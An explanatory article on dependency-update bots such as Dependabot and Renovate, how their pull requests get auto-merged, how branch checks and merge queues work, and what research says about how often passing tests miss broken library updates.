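# Dependency-update bots and auto-merge as a precedent for automated committers

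## What does a dependency-update bot do?

A dependency-update bot is a rule-based program that watches for new versions of the outside code a software project uses and proposes edits to adopt them. The best known are Dependabot, which belongs to the code-hosting site GitHub, and its rival Renovate. Many projects use auto-merge, which accepts the bots' proposals automatically once tests pass, without a person deciding on each change. This made update bots some of the first programs that large numbers of people allowed to change software without reading the changes. Coding agents (language models with tools for reading a project's files, editing any of them and running commands) now propose changes in the same places. GitHub's yearly statistical review, *Octoverse* (2025), counted more than a million proposals from the company's Copilot coding agent between May and September 2025.

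### One project and one library

A small website might list articles, newest first, and keep them in a MongoDB database. It talks to the database through `mongodb`, a free library that other people write and publish. The library is a dependency of the website, meaning outside code that the project uses. It is a direct dependency because the project names it. The library has its own dependencies, which become transitive dependencies of the website even though nobody working on the website chose them. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) puts the total number of dependencies for a typical project at anywhere from tens to thousands.

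Two files record a project's dependencies. The manifest (`package.json` in a JavaScript project) lists the direct dependencies, each with the version or range of versions that the project accepts. For instance, `2.0.x` accepts any release in the 2.0 line. The lockfile records the exact version of every installed package, including transitive dependencies, so that each developer's machine and each server runs the same code.

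Library authors typically number their releases by a convention called semantic versioning. A step from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5 is a patch release, which fixes faults, and a step from 2.3 to 2.4 is a minor release, which adds features. Neither should break code that uses the library, but a major release, such as 3.0.0, may. Authors do not always follow this convention. Mirhosseini and Parnin (2017), in *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, describe how the update of `mongodb` from 2.0.x to 2.1.x, numbered as a minor release, changed the way a program had to request results in date order from `[{publish_date: -1}]` to `[["publish_date", -1]]`. Version 2.1 was therefore a breaking update for a website that sorts its articles by date. A breaking update is a new dependency version that makes the project using it fail to build, fail its tests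 or behave wrongly.

Developers on GitHub usually make a change by opening a pull request, a proposal to alter the project's repository (its stored code and history) that others can test and review before someone merges it. On many projects, a new pull request triggers continuous integration, or CI, a service that builds the project with the change applied and runs its tests. Each result appears on the pull request as a status check marked pass, fail or pending. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan, 2024) explains that a single pull request can have several status checks, such as one for the build and another for the test suite. When every check that ran has passed, the build is green. How much a green build shows depends on which checks the project has. If the website has no test that loads the article list, the `mongodb` update could pass every check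 and still scramble the front page.

### What the bot's pull request contains

An update bot does the clerical part of this work. It compares the package versions listed in a project's files with those in the registry, the public catalogue from which developers download packages, and opens a pull request when it finds a newer one. These pull requests have formulaic titles, such as "Bump boto3-stubs from 1.42.25 to 1.42.41", which Ecosyste.ms, an open index of Dependabot's pull requests, listed in early 2026.

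The bot usually replaces the old version number in the manifest with a new one and regenerates the lockfile to match. Bots also raise version numbers in the workflow files that control CI (*When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?*, 2026). The bot copies the library's release notes into the pull request description if it can find any. Dependabot could not find any for 24.8% of the pull requests that He and colleagues collected, which run up to February 2022. CI then runs, and somebody on the project merges or closes the pull request.

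The bot does not change the project's own code. On the example website, it would change 2.0 to 2.1 and leave the old sorting instruction in place. *Update from Hell* (2026) describes a real pull request in which Dependabot moved a project from version 8.1.0 of the `glob` library to version 10.3.3. The bot's own commit (one saved step of a change) updated only the dependency files. The study searched for cases like this one, where human contributors had also changed source code or tests before the update was merged. Reviewers know beforehand which files a bot will change, which is probably a large part of why people came to trust the bots. But most of the risk is in the library's new code, which the pull request does not show.

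Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, use a file named `dependabot.yml` to configure Dependabot's version updates, which follow the latest release of each dependency. The file sets how often the bot checks for new versions and how many pull requests for these updates can be open at once (five by default). In the configurations that He and colleagues read in 2022, 56.2% of the schedules were daily. Since July 2026, the bot has by default waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing a version update, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*. Dependabot also offers security updates, which replace a version that has a known vulnerability. A project can receive these without a `dependabot.yml`.

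### Greenkeeper, Renovate and Dependabot

Greenkeeper, which served projects on npm, the JavaScript package registry, was the first dependency-update bot that researchers studied. Renovate was first released in January 2017, and Dependabot launched on 26 May that year. GitHub bought Dependabot on 23 May 2019 and released a version built into the site in June 2020. Greenkeeper closed the same month, and its team joined the security company Snyk. GitHub retired the older, standalone version of Dependabot in August 2021.

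Renovate became the main alternative to Dependabot. Of the 1,823 projects that He and colleagues followed, 206 had dropped Dependabot, and too many notifications was among the most common reasons they gave. Most of these projects kept automating their updates, with 141 moving to another bot or to their own scripts. Of those 141, 122 chose Renovate.

### Do projects with bots update more?

The case for dependency-update bots begins with how often developers neglect updates. An earlier study of 4,600 Java projects, cited by He and colleagues, found that 81.5% kept outdated dependencies because developers did not know of new versions or did not want the extra work. Old versions leave known security holes open, and a project that waits for years may face a large migration when it finally has to update. A bot tells developers about new versions and does some of the work of updating. In July 2019,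 GitHub's *One million Dependabot pull requests merged* argued that the same job would otherwise have needed a full-time team of engineers, though Dependabot is GitHub's own product.

Mirhosseini and Parnin ran the first substantial test, comparing 7,470 npm projects. Of these, 2,578 used Greenkeeper, 3,619 displayed a badge that turns red when a dependency falls out of date, and 1,273 used neither. The Greenkeeper projects upgraded their dependencies 1.6 times as often as the projects with no tool. Projects with only the badge, which changes no code and opens no pull requests, upgraded 1.4 times as often. Much of the gain may therefore come from reminding people, or from the sort of team that installs a reminder. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the projects chose their own tools.

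Greenkeeper projects updated faster but also went back to an earlier version of a dependency 35% more often than projects with no tool, on average two or three days after the upgrade. Nearly a quarter of the CI builds on Greenkeeper's pull requests failed. Breaking changes were among the main concerns of the 62 developers who answered the survey, along with the difficulty of understanding what an update would do and the effort of migrating.

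Later evidence on Dependabot supports the same conclusion, with a similar limitation. He et al. measured how far 613 npm projects lagged behind the latest releases of their dependencies. The average lag fell from 74 days to 49 in the 90 days before a project adopted Dependabot, then to 25 in the 90 days after. A regression that allowed for the existing trend still found a drop of about 31 days at adoption. This is decent evidence that the bot had some effect, though a team that installs a bot may well clear its backlog by hand in the same week.

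### How many of the pull requests get merged?

Published merge rates range from about a quarter to three quarters, and most of the spread comes from which pull requests the researchers counted.

| Pull requests | Date of the data | Merged | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenkeeper, npm projects, with a CI build (Mirhosseini and Parnin) | study of 2017 | 32% | not reported |
| Greenkeeper, npm projects, without a CI build (Mirhosseini and Parnin) | study of 2017 | 26–27% | not reported |
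| Dependabot, no known vulnerability in the old version (He and colleagues) | to February 2022 | 70.13% | 0.18 days (about four hours) |
| Dependabot security updates, project had a `dependabot.yml` (He and colleagues) | to February 2022 | 73.71% | 0.18 days |
| Dependabot security updates, project had no `dependabot.yml` at the time (He and colleagues) | to February 2022 | 76.01% | 0.76 days (about 18 hours) |
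| All Dependabot pull requests on the platform (GitHub) | 2025 | about 35% | not reported |

The samples behind the table cannot show whether developers came to trust bots between 2017 and 2022. The study by He and colleagues included only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests, had at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) and were under steady development, so it excluded projects that ignored the bot. GitHub's own totals, which have no such filter, are 40.15 million pull requests opened in 2025 and 14.17 million merged. That is close to the third that Mirhosseini and Parnin found for Greenkeeper. Ecosyste.ms showed a rate of only 12% in February 2026, but its page *About Dependabot Tracker* does not explain how it counts a merge, so GitHub's figure is the better guide.

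A pull request can also go unmerged without anyone rejecting the update. When He and colleagues inspected ten closed pull requests with human activity, they found that Dependabot itself had closed nine, because a newer release had come out or a developer had already upgraded by hand. A library that publishes three versions in a week can leave two unmerged pull requests in a project whose developers are willing to update.

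In these active projects, half of the merged routine updates were merged within about four hours. The averages are longer, at 1.76 days for routine updates and 8.15 days for security updates in projects without a configuration file, because a minority take weeks to merge. Security updates were merged more often but more slowly, even though most surveyed developers said they gave them priority. One possible reason is that many warnings concern tools used only during development, so a vulnerability in them may never reach the running product.

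### How common are the bots now?

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found a Dependabot configuration file in 1,529 of 9,165 popular repositories, or about 17%. The sample began with the 10,000 repositories with the most stars, on a list retrieved on 1 May 2026, and excluded copies, archived projects and a few that could not be read.

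The true share of popular projects with an update bot must be higher, because that count leaves out Renovate users and projects that turned on Dependabot in their settings without writing a file. The second group is large across GitHub as a whole. In 2025 GitHub reported 2.668 million projects with Dependabot enabled in their settings, but only 846,000 repositories with a `dependabot.yml`. Dependabot is so common among bots of all kinds that *When Bots Join the Team* (2026), a study of projects that adopted a bot between 2016 and 2025, capped any single bot at 40% of its sample. Dependabot reached the cap with 1,200 of the 2,991 projects, while Renovate had 258.

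There are fewer figures on merging without a person. He et al. found that third-party automation, such as a CI script or an add-on app, had merged 8.17% of the Dependabot pull requests in their sample, which ran up to February 2022. Maintainers had to set this up themselves because GitHub had declined to build auto-merge into Dependabot, reasoning that a malicious release could then spread with no maintainer watching. The data are more than four years old and come from well-maintained projects.

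It is also a poor measure of how many updates anyone read. About 85% of the developers in the same survey agreed that they respond quickly to Dependabot pull requests that can be safely merged, and for many of them "safely" meant that the tests had passed. One respondent conceded that auto-merge might be somewhat dangerous but wanted it anyway, reasoning that it "basically already happens when I merge such PRs".

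## How does a bot's change get merged without a person?

Maintainers who turn on auto-merge decide once how to handle a whole class of updates, and software applies that decision to every later release in the class. Suppose the example website runs version 2.3.4 of `mongodb` and its maintainers have set Renovate to merge patch releases automatically. When version 2.3.5 comes out, it reaches the site's visitors in seven steps.

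1. The library's authors publish 2.3.5 on npm.
2. Renovate runs on a schedule, say once an hour. On its next run it finds that npm has a newer version than the website's lockfile. If the maintainers have set a cooldown, the bot holds the update back until the release is old enough.
3. Renovate creates a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with a name like `renovate/mongodb-2.x`. There it changes the version number and regenerates the lockfile. It then opens a pull request to merge this branch into the base branch, the main copy of the code.
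4. The pull request triggers CI, which installs 2.3.5, builds the website and runs its tests.
5. CI reports the results to GitHub as status checks.
6. Once the checks have passed, Renovate or GitHub merges the branch.
7. If the project deploys automatically from its base branch, the merge starts a deployment, and the live site begins to run the new version.

Nobody on the project has read the library's new code, which now has access to the website's database. As another check before step 6, a project can set rules for the base branch that require a successful deployment to a staging environment (a private copy of the site) before any merge, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*.

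### A Renovate configuration

The permission for step 6 takes only a few lines. Renovate's maintainers give this example for merging everything except major releases:

```json
{
  "packageRules": [
    {
      "matchUpdateTypes": ["minor", "patch"],
      "matchCurrentVersion": "!/^0/",
      "automerge": true
    }
  ]
}
```

- `packageRules` begins a list of rules. Each rule applies to the updates that meet its conditions, and this file has only one.
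- `matchUpdateTypes` limits the rule to minor and patch releases. Renovate still opens pull requests for major releases but leaves the merging to someone else.
- `matchCurrentVersion` leaves out any dependency whose present version starts with 0. The `^0` means "starts with 0", and the exclamation mark reverses it. Under semantic versioning, a library that has not yet reached 1.0.0 may break its users' code in any release.
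- `automerge` gives the permission itself. It is off unless the maintainers turn it on.

The file does not mention tests because Renovate by default waits for a passing check before merging. Its maintainers suggest turning auto-merge on for updates a developer would have merged anyway, and leaving it off when someone would want to read the release notes or the code first.

### Who performs the merge?

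Renovate selects the updates that qualify, but by default GitHub merges them. A person or program can turn on GitHub's auto-merge feature for an individual pull request, and GitHub then merges it as soon as it meets the base branch's requirements. Renovate turns the feature on when it opens the pull request.

If maintainers set `platformAutomerge` to `false`, Renovate merges the change itself. Each time the bot runs, it merges the change if the checks have passed. This is slower, and Renovate's maintainers ask users to wait about two hours before troubleshooting.

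Renovate can also merge an update without a pull request. If `automergeType` is `branch`, the bot creates a branch, waits for the tests and pushes the tested commit straight to the base branch. It opens a pull request only if the tests fail or stay unfinished for too long (24 hours by default, according to Renovate's *Configuration Options*). The maintainers recommend this mode to people who want fewer notifications, since a successful update leaves only a commit in the project's history. This also means that colleagues have no pull request on which to object before a successful update is merged. Even with pull requests, Renovate does not assign reviewers to an auto-merging update unless its tests fail.

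Dependabot has no such settings, so its users set up auto-merging themselves, usually with GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts called workflows in response to events in a repository. GitHub's *Automate Dependabot with Actions* includes a workflow that starts whenever a pull request opens. It checks that the author is the account `dependabot[bot]`, then looks up which dependency the pull request changes and whether the update is major, minor or patch. If the update is a patch release of one named library, the workflow runs `gh pr merge --auto`, which turns on GitHub's auto-merge.

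The Ruby programming language project uses a broader version, *Dependabot auto-merge*, which accepts minor and patch releases of any dependency. It first waits for a named group of tests to finish, checking every 30 seconds. The file's opening line credits another project's workflow as its source, so at least some of these scripts spread by copying.

Other projects use an outside app to merge the bot's changes. Mergify's *Replacing Dependabot Preview auto-merge feature* shows a rule that merges a pull request if Dependabot wrote it and a named CI check succeeded. Dependabot did not label its updates as major or minor, so Mergify suggested comparing the version numbers in the title. The title passes if it starts with "Bump" and the old and new versions have the same first number.

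Many projects require an approving review before any merge, and software can give that approval too. GitHub's guide includes a workflow that approves every Dependabot pull request, Mergify has a rule for doing so, and Renovate has two helper apps that approve its auto-merging updates. An approval on a bot's pull request is therefore weak evidence that a person looked at it.

Rules that trust a change because of the account that submitted it depend on that account being genuine. ITPro's *Hackers are spoofing themselves as GitHub's Dependabot to steal user passwords* reported that attackers have imitated Dependabot's account. Even a genuine account can submit a change that a maintainer wants to review before it is merged. The query language PRQL had a workflow that merged pull requests from three bot accounts, including Dependabot's. After the workflow merged one before a maintainer could look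 at it, PRQL's *ci* proposed sending those bots' pull requests through ordinary review.

### Why Dependabot has no auto-merge

The original, standalone Dependabot could merge its own pull requests. *Goodbye Dependabot Preview, hello Dependabot!* (2021), GitHub's announcement of that version's retirement, listed auto-merge among the features that the built-in version would lack "for the foreseeable future". GitHub's stated reason was that it always recommends "verifying your dependencies before merging them". GitHub gave this advice because it feared malicious releases. If every project automatically merged updates that passed its tests, a hijacked library would reach its users about as fast as their tests could run.

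The same announcement recommended third-party apps or GitHub Actions to users who wanted the feature back, provided they had vetted their dependencies or used only internal ones. Neither condition is enforceable, and many people wanted auto-merge without meeting them. In the survey by He and colleagues, 19 developers asked for it, and one who already had it estimated that 99.99% of the bot's pull requests merged automatically. In March 2021, shortly before the announcement, GitHub had limited what a workflow could do when a Dependabot pull request triggered it. This broke some auto-merge workflows, and several projects stopped using Dependabot.

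He and colleagues disagreed with GitHub. They argued that registries should vet new releases because individual developers have neither the time nor the expertise, and that bots should offer to merge updates automatically when tests pass, as an option for projects with thorough tests. Many developers already merge any update that passes, so requiring them to click adds a delay but very little inspection.

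The delay still has some value because other people may discover a malicious release in the meantime, but a cooldown can provide that delay more reliably than a busy maintainer. GitHub's objection is strongest where people do read the updates.

*The case for a cooldown*, GitHub's explanation of Dependabot's new default wait, still advises developers to review updates before merging them. In January 2026, GitHub retired the `@dependabot merge` comment, which let maintainers tell the bot to merge an update, and referred users to the site's general merging tools (GitHub, 2026). Dependabot no longer merges anything itself, but GitHub's documentation includes a script for merging its updates automatically. Maintainers therefore have to set up automatic merging themselves, and some will leave out part of the setup.

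### When green means less than it seems

The list of required checks is the easiest part of the setup to leave out. GitHub's auto-merge waits only for the status checks that the base branch's protection rules mark as required, and a new check is not required until somebody selects it. If the list is empty, auto-merge does not wait for any checks.

Renovate's maintainers warn about this in their *Configuration Options*: "GitHub might automerge PRs with failing tests!" They add elsewhere that the merge may happen before the tests have started or while they are still running. Even if the example website has an excellent test suite, GitHub could merge an update that fails it.

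The remedy is to set the branch's protection rules to require at least one selected check to pass. Nais, the application platform of Norway's labour and welfare administration, gives its teams a script for this. Its *Dependabot auto merge* pairs the merging workflow with commands that make a check named `test` required. Ruby's workflow has its own partial safeguard, because it waits for the named tests before asking GitHub to merge.

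A required check can also pass without running, because GitHub accepts a result of "skipped" or "neutral" as well as "successful". If a team saves money by having its test job skip pull requests from bots, every Dependabot update will meet the requirement without being tested. GitHub also accepts a result from any person or program with write access to the repository, unless the project names the one app whose results count.

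If a project has no tests, Renovate will not merge its updates unless the maintainers opt in by adding `"ignoreTests": true`. When a project sets a cooldown, Renovate posts its own status check, which passes once the release is old enough. The bot used to count this check as a pass, so an update in a project with no other checks could merge after a few days without being tested. Renovate's *feat!: internalChecksAsSuccess* changed the default so that the bot's internal checks no longer count.

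### Two updates that pass alone and fail together

Even a required test that ran and passed may have tested the wrong combination of code. Suppose the example website also uses `login-store`, an invented add-on that keeps visitors' login sessions in the same database. Two updates arrive in the same hour.

- Update A moves `mongodb` from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5, which removes an undocumented function.
- Update B moves `login-store` from 1.4.0 to 1.4.1, which starts to call that function.

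| `mongodb` | `login-store` | Who tests this pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3.4 | 1.4.0 | CI, before either update | pass |
| 2.3.5 | 1.4.0 | CI, on update A's branch | pass |
| 2.3.4 | 1.4.1 | CI, on update B's branch | pass |
| 2.3.5 | 1.4.1 | nobody | visitors cannot log in |

CI tested each of the bot's two branches, A and B, against the base branch as it stood when the bot created them. Once A merges, B's passing result applies to an outdated version of the website. If B merges too, the base branch will contain two changes that have not been tested together.

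Researchers call this a semantic conflict. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) uses a definition from 1989, in which two changes conflict when the merged program cannot satisfy the specifications of both. Common merge tools compare lines of text, as the paper points out, so they miss a semantic conflict if the two changes touch different lines.

Dependency updates do get some accidental protection, because both bot branches rewrite the lockfile. If their edits overlap there, the second branch hits a merge conflict. Renovate then rebuilds that branch on top of the current base (a rebase), and CI runs again, this time testing both updates together. If the edits are far apart in the file, the second branch merges without that test or any warning.

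GitHub guards against merging on outdated check results with a setting called "Require branches to be up to date before merging". It makes required checks strict, so a branch must contain the latest version of its base branch before it can merge. If the setting is off, the checks are loose, and a branch can merge even if its checks passed against an older version of the base.

At first, projects with required checks had to bring each pull request up to date with its base branch before merging it. This strict rule catches incompatible changes that cause no merge conflict, but GitHub (2016) made it optional because the extra test runs were a burden on teams with busy branches. The strict rule remains the default.

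#### Renovate's one merge per run

When Renovate does the merging itself, it applies a strict rule of its own. It merges a branch only if that branch is up to date, and it merges at most one per base branch each time it runs. On the example website, with hourly runs, the sequence goes like this:

1. At 9:00 Renovate creates branches for A and B. Both pass their tests.
2. At 10:00 it merges A and rebases B, which now contains both new versions.
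3. CI tests B again, and the login test fails.
4. At 11:00 Renovate finds the failure, leaves the pull request open and assigns a reviewer if the project has named one.

Renovate's rule meant to keep the base branch from breaking covers only the merges that Renovate performs. By default, GitHub does the merging, and it will merge two passing pull requests minutes apart if the required checks are loose, meaning that branches don't have to be up to date with the base branch. A project that wants Renovate's protection therefore needs either `platformAutomerge` set to `false` or strict checks on GitHub.

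The rule can also stall updates. Renovate's maintainers give the example of a bot that runs every hour on a project where people commit every 15 minutes. At each run, the update's branch has fallen behind, so Renovate rebases it, and it falls behind again before the next run. The update can't be merged until the developers pause their commits.

#### Merge queues

A merge queue avoids that stall by testing each change on top of the ones due to merge before it. The idea is older than the bots. *It's still not rocket science* (Cipriani, 2022) traces it to a CI system that Graydon Hoare, the creator of Rust, helped build around 2001. The system's one rule was that the repository should always pass all its tests.

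GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes how a merge queue tests updates before merging them. When update A joins the queue, GitHub creates a temporary branch containing the current base and A. When B joins, GitHub creates a second containing the base, A and B. CI can test both branches at the same time. If A passes but the combination fails, GitHub merges A, removes B from the queue and records the reason on B's pull request. If A fails, GitHub removes A, rebuilds B's temporary branch without A and tests the new branch.

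### What the protection costs

The delay depends mostly on how many updates arrive together. The figures below come from a simple calculation for compatible updates. It assumes that tests take 20 minutes, Renovate runs hourly, all the branches open at once, CI can test them in parallel and nobody else commits.

| Arrangement | Two updates merged after | Ten updates merged after | Test runs for ten |
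|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub merges, loose checks | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 |
| Merge queue | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 20 |
| GitHub merges, strict checks, Renovate rebases | 1 hour 20 minutes | 9 hours 20 minutes | 55 |
| Renovate merges | 2 hours | 10 hours | 55 |

Merging ten updates one at a time takes 55 runs if every remaining branch has to be rebased after each merge. The ten branches need one run each, then the first merge makes the other nine out of date and they need another, then eight do after the second merge, and so on down to one. A merge queue takes 20 runs, because each update needs one on its pull request and one in the queue.

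A ten-hour wait hardly matters for routine updates, especially in a project that already holds each release back for several days. The test runs can be a bigger problem, since many projects pay for CI by the minute. He and colleagues found three projects that had dropped Dependabot because it rebased its pull requests so often that the test runs used up their CI allowance.

Queues look efficient in the table because none of its changes fail. When a change near the front fails, or an urgent change jumps to the front, GitHub has to rebuild and retest everything behind it. Uber's queue predicts which changes will pass and abandons tests in progress when newer changes look more likely to pass. *CI at Scale* (2025) estimated that this cut short 40–65% of builds across the company's main repositories, and each abandoned change needed another build. Small changes also waited a long time behind large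 ones. Few projects merge as many changes as Uber, but GitHub recommends queues mainly for branches where many people merge many changes a day.

Bots also need extra setup to use a merge queue. The project must configure CI to test the queue's temporary branches, or the required results never arrive and the merge fails. A Dependabot workflow needs a separate access token, because GitHub's default token cannot add pull requests to a queue. Renovate's mode without pull requests does not work unless the maintainers put the bot on the queue's bypass list. Renovate can then push to the base branch without the queue's combined test, so an update can again be combined with a change it was never tested with.

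## What does a passing build show about an update?

When a project's required tests run on the right combination of versions, a passing build is evidence that an update is good. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the build would have failed if the update were bad.

The probability that an update broke something despite a passing build depends on how often updates cause breakage and how often tests detect it. Researchers have measured both rates, mostly on Java projects.

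### How much of a library do a project's tests reach?

The most thorough measurement is in *Can we trust tests to automate dependency updates?* (Hejderup and Gousios, 2022). The researchers began with 1,823 GitHub repositories that used Maven, a standard Java build tool and package system. Each displayed a badge from a CI or code-quality service, which they took as a sign that it had tests. They could build and measure 521 of them, so the results describe projects that are probably better tested than most.

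For each project, they first listed the library functions its code calls by analyzing the compiled program without running it. Then they ran the project's tests and recorded which library functions executed. A project's dependency coverage is the share of listed functions that ran. If the example website calls ten functions of `mongodb` and its tests run six of them, its coverage is 60%.

The median project's tests covered 58% of its calls into direct dependencies. When the researchers also followed calls through those libraries into transitive dependencies, the median fell to 21%. Analysing a program without running it finds some calls that never happen, so true coverage is probably a little higher. Even so, a new release can easily change a function that the project uses but its tests never run.

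Developers can reasonably argue that testing a library is its publisher's job. *Towards Supporting Open Source Library Maintainers with Community-Based Analytics* (2025) examined 50 dependent projects for each library and found that, on average, only 32% of them relied solely on functions that the library's own tests fully covered. Narrowing the gap looks fairly easy, since testing up to ten additional heavily used functions per library would raise the figure to 58%.

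### Planting faults in libraries

A test can run a function without checking its result. For example, it might load the website's article list and confirm that the page appears, but not check the order of the articles. Hejderup and Gousios therefore used mutation testing, in which a program plants small errors in code and researchers see whether any test fails. They planted the errors in the libraries, so each altered library stood in for a faulty new release.

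Each error was a simple slip of logic that replaced a plus sign with another arithmetic operator, swapped "greater than" for a different comparison, exchanged "and" for "or", or changed a number's sign. If such a slip reversed the comparison that `mongodb` uses to sort dates, the website would list its oldest articles first. A test would catch this if it checked the order of the articles and not only that the page loads.

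The researchers made 1,122,420 of these artificial updates across 262 projects. On average, a project's tests caught 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in transitive ones. Projects varied widely, with a quarter catching at least 80% of the faults in direct dependencies and about an eighth catching that share in transitive ones. A maintainer deciding whether to turn on auto-merge would learn more from measuring how many faults their own tests catch than from the average.

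The 47% also overstates the share of faults that tests would catch, because Hejderup and Gousios planted faults only in functions that the tests had already run. The tests could not have caught a fault in any other function. Average coverage of direct dependencies was 55%, so a rough estimate of the catch rate across everything a project calls is 47% of 55%, or about 26%. This estimate is probably low, because the list of calls is too long and well-covered projects are likely to have better tests too. The same calculation for transitive dependencies gives about 9%.

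### What artificial faults can and cannot show

Researchers can plant artificial faults in every library function that a project's tests run, and can do so in the same way across hundreds of projects. Collections of real faulty updates cover only particular pairs of project and library. Earlier work cited in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (Shulepov, 2026) provides some evidence that test suites which catch more planted faults also catch more real ones.

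But many real breaking updates are unlike the planted faults. Library updates often break the projects that use them by removing a function or changing what it accepts. In Java, many such changes stop the project from compiling, so CI catches them even if the project has no useful tests. JavaScript has no such compiler check, so a missing function may go unnoticed until something calls it. Other real faults, such as a slowdown that appears only under heavy traffic, are harder to catch than the planted ones. The 47% also doesn't apply to malicious releases, because code that copies passwords to a stranger while returning all the right results will pass an ordinary test suite.

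Hejderup and Gousios also examined 22 real Dependabot pull requests over two weeks in April 2020, spending one to four hours on each to trace how the library's changes would affect the project. They judged 15 updates safe and four unsafe, and the other three were for libraries the project never used. Tests passed on three of the four unsafe updates. One of those three changed how a text-handling library scores the similarity of two strings, which would have broken the logic of a media server. The project's maintainers confirmed the problem.

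Of the 22 updates, 20 passed their tests, and three of those 20 (15%) were unsafe. That rate is high, but the sample is tiny, and "unsafe" meant that the update could change the program's behaviour, not that it had harmed users. The result still shows that unsafe updates can pass tests even when nobody has planted a fault.

The same researchers built an alternative called Uppdatera, which compares the old and new library code instead of running tests. It flags an update if the project can reach any function whose logic has changed. Uppdatera caught 74% of the planted faults in direct dependencies and 64% in transitive ones, and it flagged all four unsafe pull requests. It also flagged seven of the 15 safe ones, often because a library's developers had tidied up a function without changing what it did. Tests wrongly failed only one of the 15. That many false alarms would make Uppdatera an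 irritating gate for auto-merge, but reviewers could use its flags to decide where to look.

A newer measurement gives a lower figure, for software with weaker checks. Shulepov changed one experimental setting at a time in machine-learning research repositories, for example the random seed or how the data were split. Some changes loosened a dependency from an exact version to that version or anything later. Of 39 planned cases, 24 could be run, and one of those turned out to change nothing. The repositories' existing checks detected two of the other 23 changes, or 8.7%, and both were loosened dependencies. A missed change does not always mean the checks failed, because a newer library version may work perfectly well. The percentage is also very weak evidence because it is based on only 23 cases.

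### From a catch rate to the odds of a bad merge

Let *b* be the share of updates that break something in a project, and *d* the share of those breaking updates that its tests catch. Then:

**chance that a green update is broken = b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + 1 − b)**

The top of the fraction is the share of all updates that are broken but still pass. The bottom is the share of all updates that pass, whether broken or working.

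If 5% of updates break something and tests catch 47% of those, then 50 of every 1,000 updates are broken and the tests stop 23 or 24 of them. The other 26 or 27 pass, along with the 950 updates that work, so about 2.7% of passing updates are broken. A project that automatically merges 200 passing updates, which takes about a year at four a week, should expect five or six broken ones. If it merged 200 updates without tests, it should expect ten.

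The formula assumes that a working update always passes, but tests sometimes fail for unrelated reasons. Developers know this. Rombaut and colleagues found that people merged 28% of the Dependabot pull requests whose CI had failed. These false alarms waste time but barely change the chance that a passing update is broken. If one working update in ten failed by accident, that chance would rise from 2.7% to 3.0%.

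The two inputs matter much more. This table gives the expected number of broken updates among 200 green ones:

| Updates that break something | Tests catch 26% | Tests catch 47% | Tests catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| 8% | 12.1 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| 12% | 18.3 | 13.5 | 5.3 |

The 26% column uses the rough estimate that includes functions no test runs, and the 80% column uses the level that the best quarter of projects reached on direct dependencies. Moving from 47% to 80% removes about three-fifths of the bad merges but requires writing many tests. Maintainers can also lower *b* without writing tests by auto-merging only the less risky updates, which they usually pick by version number.

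### How often do minor and patch releases break things?

Renovate's example rule for merging minor and patch releases relies on library authors following semantic versioning. Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017), in *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository*, tested that assumption by comparing successive releases of about 22,000 libraries in a July 2011 copy of Java's main public package registry. They counted a change as breaking if a program compiled against the old version might no longer link to the new one, for instance because a function had been removed.

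About a third of all releases contained at least one breaking change. Minor releases were as likely to contain one as major releases, which suggested that the version number was nearly useless as a warning.

In *Breaking Bad?* (2021), Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues repeated the work with a more accurate comparison tool and releases up to 2018, and reached a milder conclusion. They also examined how many of the projects using a library would break with a new release, which matters more to someone running a bot.

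| Type of release | Contains a breaking change, to 2011 (Raemaekers and colleagues) | Contains a breaking change, to 2018 (Ochoa and colleagues) | Dependent projects it would break, to 2018 (Ochoa and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 35.9% | 61.8% | 11.7% |
| Minor | 35.7% | 37.9% | 7.8% |
| Patch | 23.8% | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| Before version 1.0 | not counted | 26.7% | 16.8% |

Raemaekers and colleagues found breaking changes in 29.0% of minor and patch releases combined, and Ochoa and colleagues found them in 20.1%. Most of that gap seems to come from the different dates of the releases studied. When Ochoa and colleagues applied their method to the 2011 data, they got 30.5%, almost the same as the original study. Library authors apparently became more careful after that.

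The disagreement about major releases has a different cause. Ochoa and colleagues left out packages that no outside project used, along with parts of libraries that their developers had marked as unstable. On the same 2011 data, their method found breaking changes in 72.7% of major releases and about half of minor ones, where the original study had found no difference between the two. Their sample is closer to what an update bot deals with, so the version number does give some indication of whether an update contains breaking changes.

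The last column gives the value to use for *b*. Most breaking changes affect parts of a library that a given project doesn't use, which is why a patch release breaks only about one dependent project in 20. The assumed 5% is therefore about right for patch releases and a bit low for minor ones. Restricting auto-merge to patch releases helps modestly. In a project that merges equal numbers of minor and patch updates, with tests that catch 47% of breakages, it cuts the expected number of bad merges in 200 from about seven to between five and six. The figures also support Renovate's advice to exclude libraries that have not reached version 1.0, since their releases broke a larger share of projects than major releases did.

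Projects that have fallen behind on updates are probably more likely to hit a breaking change when they do update. *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* (2023) took 18,415 Java packages, updated their outdated dependencies, and found that 11.58% of the updates contained a breaking change that affected the package. Many of those updates presumably skipped several releases.

The best figures for *b* and *d* describe mostly different kinds of breakage, which is a weakness when the formula combines them. For *b*, the studies of Java releases by Raemaekers and Ochoa both counted changes to a library's interface, which are the changes a Java compiler is most likely to catch. Neither counted changes in behaviour, where a function keeps its name but gives a different answer. For *d*, Hejderup and Gousios planted faults of exactly that kind. Changes in behaviour may well be common. Ochoa and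 colleagues cite an earlier study that found some in 76.5% of the releases it examined, though many of those changes would not matter to a given project.

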